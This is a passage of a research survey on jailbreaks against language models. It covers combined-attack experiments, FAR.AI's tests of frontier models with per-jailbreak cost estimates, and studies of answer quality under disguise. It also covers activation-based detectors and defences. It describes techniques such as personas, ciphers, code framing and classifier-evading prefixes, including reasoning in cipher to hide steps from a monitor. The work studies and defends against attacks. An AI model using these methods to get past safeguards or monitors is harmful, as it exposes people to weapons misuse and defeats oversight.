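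The effect of a part also depends on what else is in the prompt. The scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points when added to the bare request and by 39.4 points when the instructions were already there. The difference, 34.0 points, is called the interaction. Including a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, brings the average interaction to 35.0 points. When the persona is also present, the average falls to −9.2 points, so the scenario and the instructions each still help but no longer strengthen each other. One likely reason is that the persona with either of them already succeeds about half the time, which leaves less room to improve.

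Refusals and harmful answers need separate scores. The refusal column lists almost the same rate for the persona with the scenario (23.6%) as for the scenario with the instructions (23.7%), but their rates of harmful answers differ by 15 percentage points. A keyword search for refusals would have rated the two combinations as equally dangerous.

The judge's labels are the main weakness. A language model scored the replies and marked 9,302 of 58,496 as uncertain. It had counted most of these as harmful answers. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move if every uncertain or unclassified label were wrong in the least favourable way. The scenario would still add at least 9.9 points when the instructions are present, and the instructions would add at least 17.9 points when the scenario is present. But the interaction, estimated at 35.0, could be anywhere from −10.2 to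 64.4, so the evidence that the parts help is stronger than the evidence about how they interact.

In a follow-up test of Llama 3.1 8B with one of the four prompts, the scenario and instructions together led the model to produce harmful content in reply to 31.4% of harmless requests. Only 14.3% of the replies were helpful and safe, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off topic. The added text evidently elicited some harmful content by itself. Part of the rise in harmful answers may therefore come from this text rather than from a weaker tendency to refuse the request.

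Since Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their parts to fit together, their experiment can't show how often an arbitrary combination would work. It doesn't test the overload hypothesis either, because each part adds both work for the model and a reason to comply. A test of overload would replace one part with a neutral task of the same length and difficulty, such as sorting a list of unrelated words. If refusals fell just as much, the amount of work would be the cause, but if they didn't fall, the content of the original part must have mattered.

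## The July 2026 test of combined attacks on frontier models

Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the parts of a prompt can strengthen each other in attacks on small open models. Companies that run the largest models usually add filters and monitors, so a combination that gets past refusal training may still fail. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested combined attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. Many attacks worked reliably against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none worked reliably against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

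### Sixty-seven building blocks

Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely.

| Group | Number | What it does | Example with the bread question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request | A cookbook page with a gap where the bread recipe belongs |
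| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure | The model plays a master baker |
| Transform | 17 | Encodes the text or turns it into an image | ROT13 |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the first reply | "Please explain the kneading in more detail." |

Every attack has exactly one core strategy. It can include any set of augmentations, which gives 2²¹ possibilities, along with one of the 17 transforms or none and one of the six follow-ups or none. If all of these fitted together, the number of attacks would be

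23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 = 6,077,546,496

or about 6 billion. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 10⁸, which is at least 1.6% of this ceiling. Rules about which techniques can go together presumably account for the difference. Most of the size comes from the augmentations, since each new one doubles the ceiling, while an eighteenth transform would add less than 6%. Blocking ciphers would therefore leave a huge number of readable combinations.

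The researchers tested 1,500 variants. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, with each core strategy appearing in about 43. One red-teamer designed the other 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies, and chose the remaining parts from experience of what tends to work. The red-teamer did not tailor the variants to a particular model or domain.

### How a variant qualifies as universal

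Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain. Each domain has 72 requests, so the same variant has to work on at least 54 of them with only the request changed. This is a much stricter test than Huang's, in which a request counted as broken if any of 25 compositions worked.

Half of the requests openly state a harmful purpose, while the rest ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself and don't mention a purpose. Two outside specialists rated each technical request and checked whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The technical requests largely avoid the problem in the studies of style, where rewording may have changed a request's meaning. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where some of the information has legitimate uses.

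Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers tested them in three stages.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage uses only 60,000 prompts per model and discards few strong attacks. If requests succeed independently, a variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests. A variant with a true rate of 25% has an 11% chance, and the later stages would almost certainly eliminate it if it got through.

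As a control, the researchers sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies passed the judge. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the attacks' high success rates. The weaker models also identified the requests as harmful. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 to classify them, it either labelled the request as harmful or blocked it in all but one case.

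### The judge's mistakes

Red-teamers at FAR.AI labelled 600 replies by hand to check the automated judge. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured success rate shows how much these errors could matter. For a variant to reach a measured rate of 75%, its true rate α would have to satisfy

0.764α + 0.023(1 − α) = 0.75

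which gives α ≈ 0.98. If the judge made mistakes equally often on every variant, an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to be counted as universal.

The real threshold was probably lower, because the researchers labelled replies to attacks of all strengths, and replies to the strongest attacks are likely to be more complete and so easier to recognise. But most of the errors lower the published counts, which are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

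In biology, the judge missed 33.3% of real successes and produced no false alarms. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score 66.7% on average, below the threshold. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It is still some evidence, because ten of the expert's variants reached the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

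### Two models failed and two held

The next table counts the variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random variants | Of 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

An attacker who assembled variants at random would need about 16 attempts, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 (1,000/63) and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,000/18). On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

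The random variants help to explain the gap, because the program included or left out each technique independently. Timm and colleagues could therefore measure a technique's average effect as

lift = success rate of variants with it − success rate of variants without it

The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to the random program all had a positive lift. Lift is an average over everything else in the prompt, so it can't show whether two techniques reinforce each other or interfere. Some techniques helped on both weak models and in every domain, while others helped in some domains and were counterproductive elsewhere.

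The expert's jailbreaks and the random variants did best on nearly the same domains and models, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert therefore did not find new kinds of weakness. However, the expert's jailbreaks more often worked in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

The published results show that combined attacks can defeat current commercial models, but they don't compare the combinations with their core strategies used alone, so they don't show how much of the success came from combining. The smaller factorial experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues remains more informative on this question.

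A newer model is not necessarily safer. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. It also had more in total among the random variants. The two strongest models had no universal jailbreaks, but neither did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

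### Where the requests were stopped

Some systems reject a request before the model begins to write. Timm and colleagues found that this happened to at least 80% of plain requests about biology on each of the four models. This early check may explain why no random variant was universal in biology on any of them.

Claude Fable 5 rejected every plain request in every domain at this stage. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected most requests about biology and cyberattacks, but at most 2.8% of those about chemistry. Yet no variant was universal against it in chemistry, so its resistance there probably depends more on the model's own refusals or a later check. Outsiders can't tell which from this test, because they see only whether a harmful answer arrives.

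The results also don't show how many harmless requests each model refuses. All 360 test requests are harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would score perfectly in that domain. Including each model's false-positive rate in the ranking would show whether the most resistant models also refuse many harmless requests.

### What a jailbreak costs

The figures of $58 and $278 are the average costs per universal jailbreak found by a random search. The whole search therefore cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278). FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure, $24, for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. It also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but in the technical results no variant was universal in biology on that model.

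Most attackers need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to someone who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried

This imagined attacker tests each variant on eight requests and continues only if at least four succeed. Confirming a promising variant takes 103 attempts in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If 10% of variants pass the first check, the average is

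8 + 0.10 × (103 − 8) = 17.5

attempts per variant instead of 103. The estimate also adjusts for near copies. Ten successful variants of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated successes, so near copies raise the expected cost.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in the cyber domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581, again excluding biology. On Grok 4.5, the cyber domain was the cheapest to break by the simple average, but by this method it is the most expensive of the four broken domains. The cost for each domain therefore depends heavily on the method, although the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

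All these figures cover only what the companies charge for using their models, and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques. They are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to what a real attacker would spend, which could be more without the software or less with an expert's help.

### What zero successes in a thousand rule out

Suppose that a share p of all valid variants are universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that 1,000 random variants include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

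p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If more than about 0.3% of the variants were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would have had a more than 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding none therefore makes a higher share unlikely for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, 0.3% of 10⁸ variants is still 300,000. The limit is also much looser for any one core strategy, because zero successes in about 43 random variants rule out only a share above 6.7%. The judge's mistakes weaken the result further. If the procedure recognised only half of the universal jailbreaks in the sample, the overall limit would double to about 0.6%.

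The expert's variants provide stronger evidence. Of the same 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference between the models is real. The researchers also ran the first stage on the two strongest models at a medium reasoning level. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so this setting should have made the attacks more likely to succeed.

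Using the 0.3% limit, FAR.AI estimates that if a universal jailbreak exists in a domain where the search found none, an attacker searching at random would need to spend more than $14,200 to find it. The figure is the same for every model and domain without a success, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so readers can't use it to tell which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

These limits apply only to the kinds of attack that Timm and colleagues sampled. They excluded every method that adapts the attack to the target's replies. For example, they allowed a language model to rewrite a request once, but not to rewrite it again after reading the target's refusal. They also fixed the follow-up messages in advance. They left out adaptive attacks because a separate search for each target would have been too expensive, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against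 the most robust models.

Before this test, adaptive attackers at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier system they tested, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Defences had improved, however. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The two strongest models in FAR.AI's test are newer than Davies's talk, so the institute's record doesn't show that they would also fail, but it is a good reason not to treat zero successes as proof of security.

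### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues turned their test into the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets usable help in the five domains. The researchers stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. If a model fails, its developer has not adopted defences that competitors have described publicly and already use.

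They recommend several layers of defence, since an attack that defeats one layer may not defeat another. Filters should decode common encodings and read text inside images. They should also consider the whole conversation, because a harmful request may be spread over several messages. Developers can also monitor the model's activations and check its reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before an encoded answer appears. They should test combinations of techniques as well as single ones.

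The developers of the strongest systems had been improving layered defences for more than a year, which supports the recommendation to use several layers. But no layer was switched off during the test, so the results can't show which layers made these systems strong.

### Models released since July

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a separate set of tests, includes several models from November 2026. It measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks of one or more messages.

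| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because an attack that works on half of the requests raises the rate per attempt but isn't universal. But they show that jailbreaks still sometimes work on current models, and that Google's model was more vulnerable than OpenAI's in this test too.

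Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people can adapt their attacks to a model's replies, which FAR.AI's program could not do. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The most resistant model was GPT-6.1 Terra, against which 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, even that rate would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, but for some requests an attacker may need only one answer.

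### Whether the disguise spoils the answer

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model's answers worse. FAR.AI's judge checked whether replies were relevant and specific, but not whether they were correct, and the people who checked the judge were not weapons specialists. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured correctness directly in their experiment with harmless biology questions.

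Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and the rest relied on methods such as role play and false instructions. Many came from people who had been trying to break Anthropic's real defences, and some stacked several techniques. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question, such as telling the model to decode the text before thinking about it, and kept the best score. They did the same for questions without a jailbreak. Their measure is

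loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak)/(accuracy without it)

The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The last column is the average of the losses on the five sets, so it can differ slightly from a loss calculated from the other two columns.

| Claude model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
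| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The loss of accuracy shrinks steadily as the models become more capable. With maximum reasoning, Opus 4.6 was more accurate on all five sets under a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 was without one. An attacker may therefore get better answers by jailbreaking a strong model than by using a weaker model that answers freely.

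The true losses may be larger than measured, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. This matters most for the weakest models, which failed to decode some of the ciphers. The study also covers only one company's models, and Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

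Averaged over all the models, the loss in accuracy was 21.8% on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. For Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, nearly two thirds of the average loss came from the set about planning gene-cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its losses on the other four sets ranged from 0% to 6.3%.

Jailbreaks that added more text tended to cause a larger loss in answer quality, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The pattern held separately for jailbreaks with and without ciphers. The loss did not clearly depend on how unusual the text looked. Since extra layers usually lengthen the prompt, this suggests that stacking disguises somewhat lowers the quality of the answers an attacker gets. But the correlation is across different jailbreaks, and nobody tested the effect directly by adding layers to the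 same attack one at a time.

Long tasks may be harder to disguise than single questions. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave 30 biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The tasks required searching and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40.0%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question sets, though a better attack might reduce it less. In the five cipher attacks, the model was supposed to keep working in the cipher so that a monitor couldn't read its steps, but it often slipped back into plain text, which would have made the attacks easier to catch.

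Timm and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the loss of quality disappears as models improve. The results on single questions roughly support that claim, but the experiment with longer tasks does not. Both groups conclude, more cautiously, that developers shouldn't rely on the loss as a safeguard.

Jailbreaks that got past a classifier also tended to make the model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues applied their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models and checked how often Anthropic's classifier let the exchange through. The classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks almost every time. Some complicated ciphers got through in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an adaptive attack of the kind FAR.AI excluded, was an important exception. It repeatedly queries the classifier to find a short text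 that, placed before a request, makes the classifier miss it. The request stays readable, so the model doesn't have to decode it.

This attack evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Improving its evasion did not make the answers worse. The evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier allowed, including any in which the model refused, so it does not measure how often the attack produced harmful answers. The three models are also older than Claude Fable 5.

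## What combined attacks change inside a model, and detectors built on it

FAR.AI could see only whether an attack produced a harmful answer. With open models, researchers can also record activations and compare those from a plain request with those from a jailbroken version of it. They have found that models represent harm and refusal separately in their activations, and that attacks differ in which representation they weaken. Several defences from 2026 rely on these representations. Most of the experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

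### Computing a refusal direction

The standard method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests, which it refuses, and a set of harmless ones, which it answers. They record the activations at one layer and one token position, average them over each set, and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction v, a vector of length 1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 prompts of each kind.

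Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 5) and (3, 1), whose mean is (4, 3), and two harmless ones give (0, −1) and (2, −1), whose mean is (1, −1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation h has position v · h along this direction, which is 7 and 2.6 for the harmful requests and −0.8 and 0.4 for the harmless ones.

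A direction that separates the two sets might only accompany refusal without causing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports two experiments that test this. In the first, the researchers removed the part of every activation that lies along v, replacing h with

h − (v · h)v

In the small example, (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose position along v is 0. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second experiment, the researchers added r to the activations on harmless requests, which would move the harmless mean in the example from (1, −1) to (4, 3). The models then refused those requests, so the direction affects whether a model refuses.

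These experiments don't show what the direction represents. The two sets of requests differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse them, so the difference of means mixes the two.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by measuring them at different token positions. In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark the end of the user's turn. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, while the refusal direction comes from the fixed tokens after it.

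They then pushed the activations along each direction in turn. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing how harmful they interpreted the instructions to be. According to a post about the work, a model may internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it. This could explain some false refusals, such as refusing to answer questions about killing a Python process.

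If the signals for harmfulness and refusal are separate, a jailbreak can work in at least two ways. The disguise may keep the activations from moving along the harmfulness direction, so nothing prompts a refusal. Or the activations may move along that direction as usual, but the model answers anyway. A probe for harm can catch the second kind of attack but may miss the first.

### Three attacks with three patterns

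Chua and colleagues measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B. They used three attacks. DAN ("Do Anything Now") gives the model a persona without rules, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
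|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Both accounts are therefore right about some attacks. DAN left the harm signal intact, while PAIR and CodeAttack removed it.

The result for PAIR is odd because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. It also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. It at least shows that a high reading on the refusal direction at one layer does not guarantee a refusal. The researchers plotted only successful attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether failed attempts look different.

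The last column comes from the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm signal appeared there even when it was absent from the prompt. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, but too late to change its reply. Part of this signal may come from the harmful words the model has just written, which are easier to recognise than a disguised request.

### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

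*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compares many more attacks. A first version appeared in 2024, and the published version covers 26 types of jailbreak on seven open models. Most of the jailbreak types come from Wei and colleagues' collection.

For each type of attack that worked, the researchers took up to 282 harmful requests and subtracted the activations on the plain version from those on the jailbroken version, at the last token of the instruction. They averaged these differences to get a "jailbreak vector", the average shift in activations for that type of attack. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

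The main experiment tested whether undoing one attack's shift also stops other attacks. The researchers reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting one attack's vector from the model's activations, both as it processed the prompt and as it wrote its reply. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over vectors and attacks. For the last column, the researchers first removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along the harmfulness direction.

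| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harm part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

A vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all other types. Removing its harm component made it much less effective, except on MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harm signal is a central mechanism in most jailbreaks, though not the only one.

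The size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict how well an attack worked. Poems and unrelated distracting tasks lowered the signal most but were not the most successful attacks. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play attack lowered it much less and still succeeded about 96% of the time.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector might also stop other attacks simply by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, which would explain part of the result even if the attacks share no mechanism. Jailbreak vectors mostly point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the activations towards it. Ball and colleagues had already found that such a push makes models refuse harmless questions. As a partial check, the researchers gave the models exam questions while subtracting the vectors. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on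 Qwen. The models could evidently still answer many ordinary questions, but a test with harmless requests in jailbreak form would have been more informative.

An earlier experiment suggests that different attack methods work through different mechanisms. Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B, using 35 attack methods. They trained linear probes to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right 93% of the time when their training data included the same attack methods. When the researchers left one method at a time out of the training data and tested on it, average accuracy fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network reached 59%. For some methods, the predictions were worse than chance.

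The two studies addressed different questions. Successful and failed attempts might both weaken the harm signal, so this change could be common to many attacks but a poor guide to which ones succeed. A new attack could also shift all of a probe's scores in one direction, which would make the probe inaccurate at a fixed threshold even if successful attempts still scored higher than failed ones. The held-out tests were also small, with 62 to 202 attempts each. Still, Kirch and colleagues' result suggests that high accuracy on familiar attacks is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

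### What a combination could add

If one transformation weakens the harm signal and another weakens the refusal signal, combining them can weaken both. Two transformations can also weaken the same signal. Suppose a probe flags any request with a harm score above 1, and a harmful request scores 3 before it is transformed. One transformation lowers the score by 1.5 and another lowers it by 1, so the probe still flags the request when either is used alone, at scores of 1.5 and 2. If the reductions add up, the request scores 0.5 when both are used, and the probe doesn't flag it.

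The shifts may not be additive, and none of these studies measured a combination alongside its separate parts. Recording activations for all eight versions in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment would show how each part changes the two signals and whether the parts interact.

The closest evidence comes from Ball and colleagues, who used one combined jailbreak on the Llama models because most simpler attacks failed there. It joins a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse, and a string of characters found by automated search to make compliance more likely. On Llama 2 13B, they compared it with an attack that hides the request among unrelated tasks. Subtracting either attack's vector stopped all 37 successful prompts, including those from the other attack. The combined attack therefore did not need a wholly different correction from the simpler one, although here too the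 subtraction may make the model refuse more of everything.

### When a direction measures wording

The difference of means includes every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful examples are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the direction will partly separate commands from questions. Ball and colleagues reduced this problem by having ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure.

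*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that different categories of harm don't share a single direction. It also warns that a high AUROC on familiar data can be misleading, because directions can reflect surface features of the text.

According to another forum analysis, from 2026, a supposed danger direction mostly tracks register, here meaning whether a text is a command or a statement. The analysis used nine small models and 20 sets of four short texts. Each set covered a harmful and a harmless topic, each written as both a command and a statement. By its measure, register had about eight times as large an effect as topic.

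The design is too weak to support a general conclusion. The direction came from stock phrases for refusing and agreeing, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. Some of the models had little or no refusal training. A statement about a dangerous object also contains no request, so it would be unsurprising for a model to process it differently from a command.

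The analysis then tested a second direction, taken from matched harmful and harmless commands, and found that it still mostly reflected register. But it used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average difference that the standard method keeps. The analysis is a good argument for matching the wording of the two sets, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 experiments, in which removing and adding the refusal direction changed models' behaviour.

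### Why a disguised request should leave a trace

The main argument for reading activations instead of text is that a model can't answer a disguised request without working out its meaning. But the model may not do this before it starts replying. It could decode the request piece by piece as it writes, so a detector applied only at the end of the prompt might find nothing. Chua and colleagues' results for CodeAttack are consistent with this, since both signals were weak in the prompt and stronger in the reply.

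The argument also does not guarantee that the meaning appears in a form the probe can recognise. The activations may represent the topic of a disguised request without resembling those of the plain harmful requests in the probe's training data. Sel, He and colleagues (2026) also note in *Trojan-Speak* that a probe can recognise encoded content only if the model can decode it.

Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13 attacks, so their evidence for a shared mechanism covers readable disguises much better than ciphers.

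### Retraining the model's activations

These findings can be used to change the model itself. Circuit breakers, a defence from 2024, fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful content move away from those that would normally lead it to continue. The training also keeps activations on ordinary text close to what they were. When an attack gets the model to start a harmful answer, the text tends to break off or turn into nonsense. The training uses harmful content instead of examples of jailbreaks, so the attacks in the original tests were new to the model. Those tests did not compare combined attacks with the individual transformations that make them up.

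Chua and colleagues use their two directions in a more targeted way. Their method, HARC, trains the model so that the harm and refusal signals appear together. If a and b measure how closely the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, the training loss on a harmful prompt includes

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where m is a target level. Suppose that m = 0.5 and a persona attack gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either. The same rule applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm until then.

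HARC cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts to Llama produced both signals at the end of the prompt, as plain harmful requests do. HARC requires changing the model's weights, unlike the three detectors that follow.

### Separating the goal from its framing

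*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a goal and a framing. If a prompt asks for a speech in a play where a miller explains how to bake bread, the goal is to learn how to bake bread and the framing is the play. The paper's detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framings.

A small network learns to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. It trains on 6,269 prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote to include the same goal in different framings and the same framing with different goals. The network reads an unmodified model's activations and produces one vector for the goal and another for the framing. Training brings goal vectors closer together when prompts share a goal, does the same for framing vectors when prompts share a framing, and discourages overlap between the two kinds of vector. The network must also reconstruct the original activations from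 both vectors, which keeps it from simply discarding information.

FrameShield then learns what harmless framings look like from about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales their framing vectors so that each coordinate varies equally, and finds the coordinates that account for 80% of the original variation. A new prompt's score is the sum of the squares of its other rescaled coordinates. If its rescaled vector is (1, 0.5, 2) and only the first two coordinates are among those that account for the 80%, the score is 2² = 4. FrameShield flags scores above the 95th percentile for harmless prompts, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of prompts like those it learned from.

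On the researchers' own collection, a version of the detector that picks the most informative layer was right 74% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, was right 59% to 75% of the time.

The separation between goal and framing is far from complete. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. The detector may depend on this remaining information about the goal. Many of the harmless prompts use the same kinds of story as the harmful ones, such as advice for a film script, so a detector would have trouble telling them apart by framing alone. Farzam and colleagues accept some overlap and argue that removing it could discard signals useful for detection.

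The study also tested FrameShield on categories of harm left out of its harmless reference set. For the version that picks a layer, accuracy rose on three of the eight models and fell on the other five, from 94% to 65% in the worst case. The test used unseen goals but not unseen kinds of attack. Some prompts combine a role, a fictional purpose and a required opening for the reply, but the study gives no separate results for them. It deals only with fluent text, so it didn't cover ciphers.

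### Skipping the layers that react to a jailbreak

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) look for a difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts at every layer, and then intervene in the model. For each layer, they arrange the activations in a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt, token and position in the activation vector. They use tensor decomposition to approximate this array with 20 simple patterns, so that 20 numbers describe each prompt. They then train a small classifier on these numbers to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

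Each layer's classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt is a jailbreak. If the estimate exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer. The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its ability to refuse removed, so that the model's own refusals couldn't affect the result. Skipping layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention part of those layers, which moves information between tokens, blocked 61 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to 8 harmless prompts.

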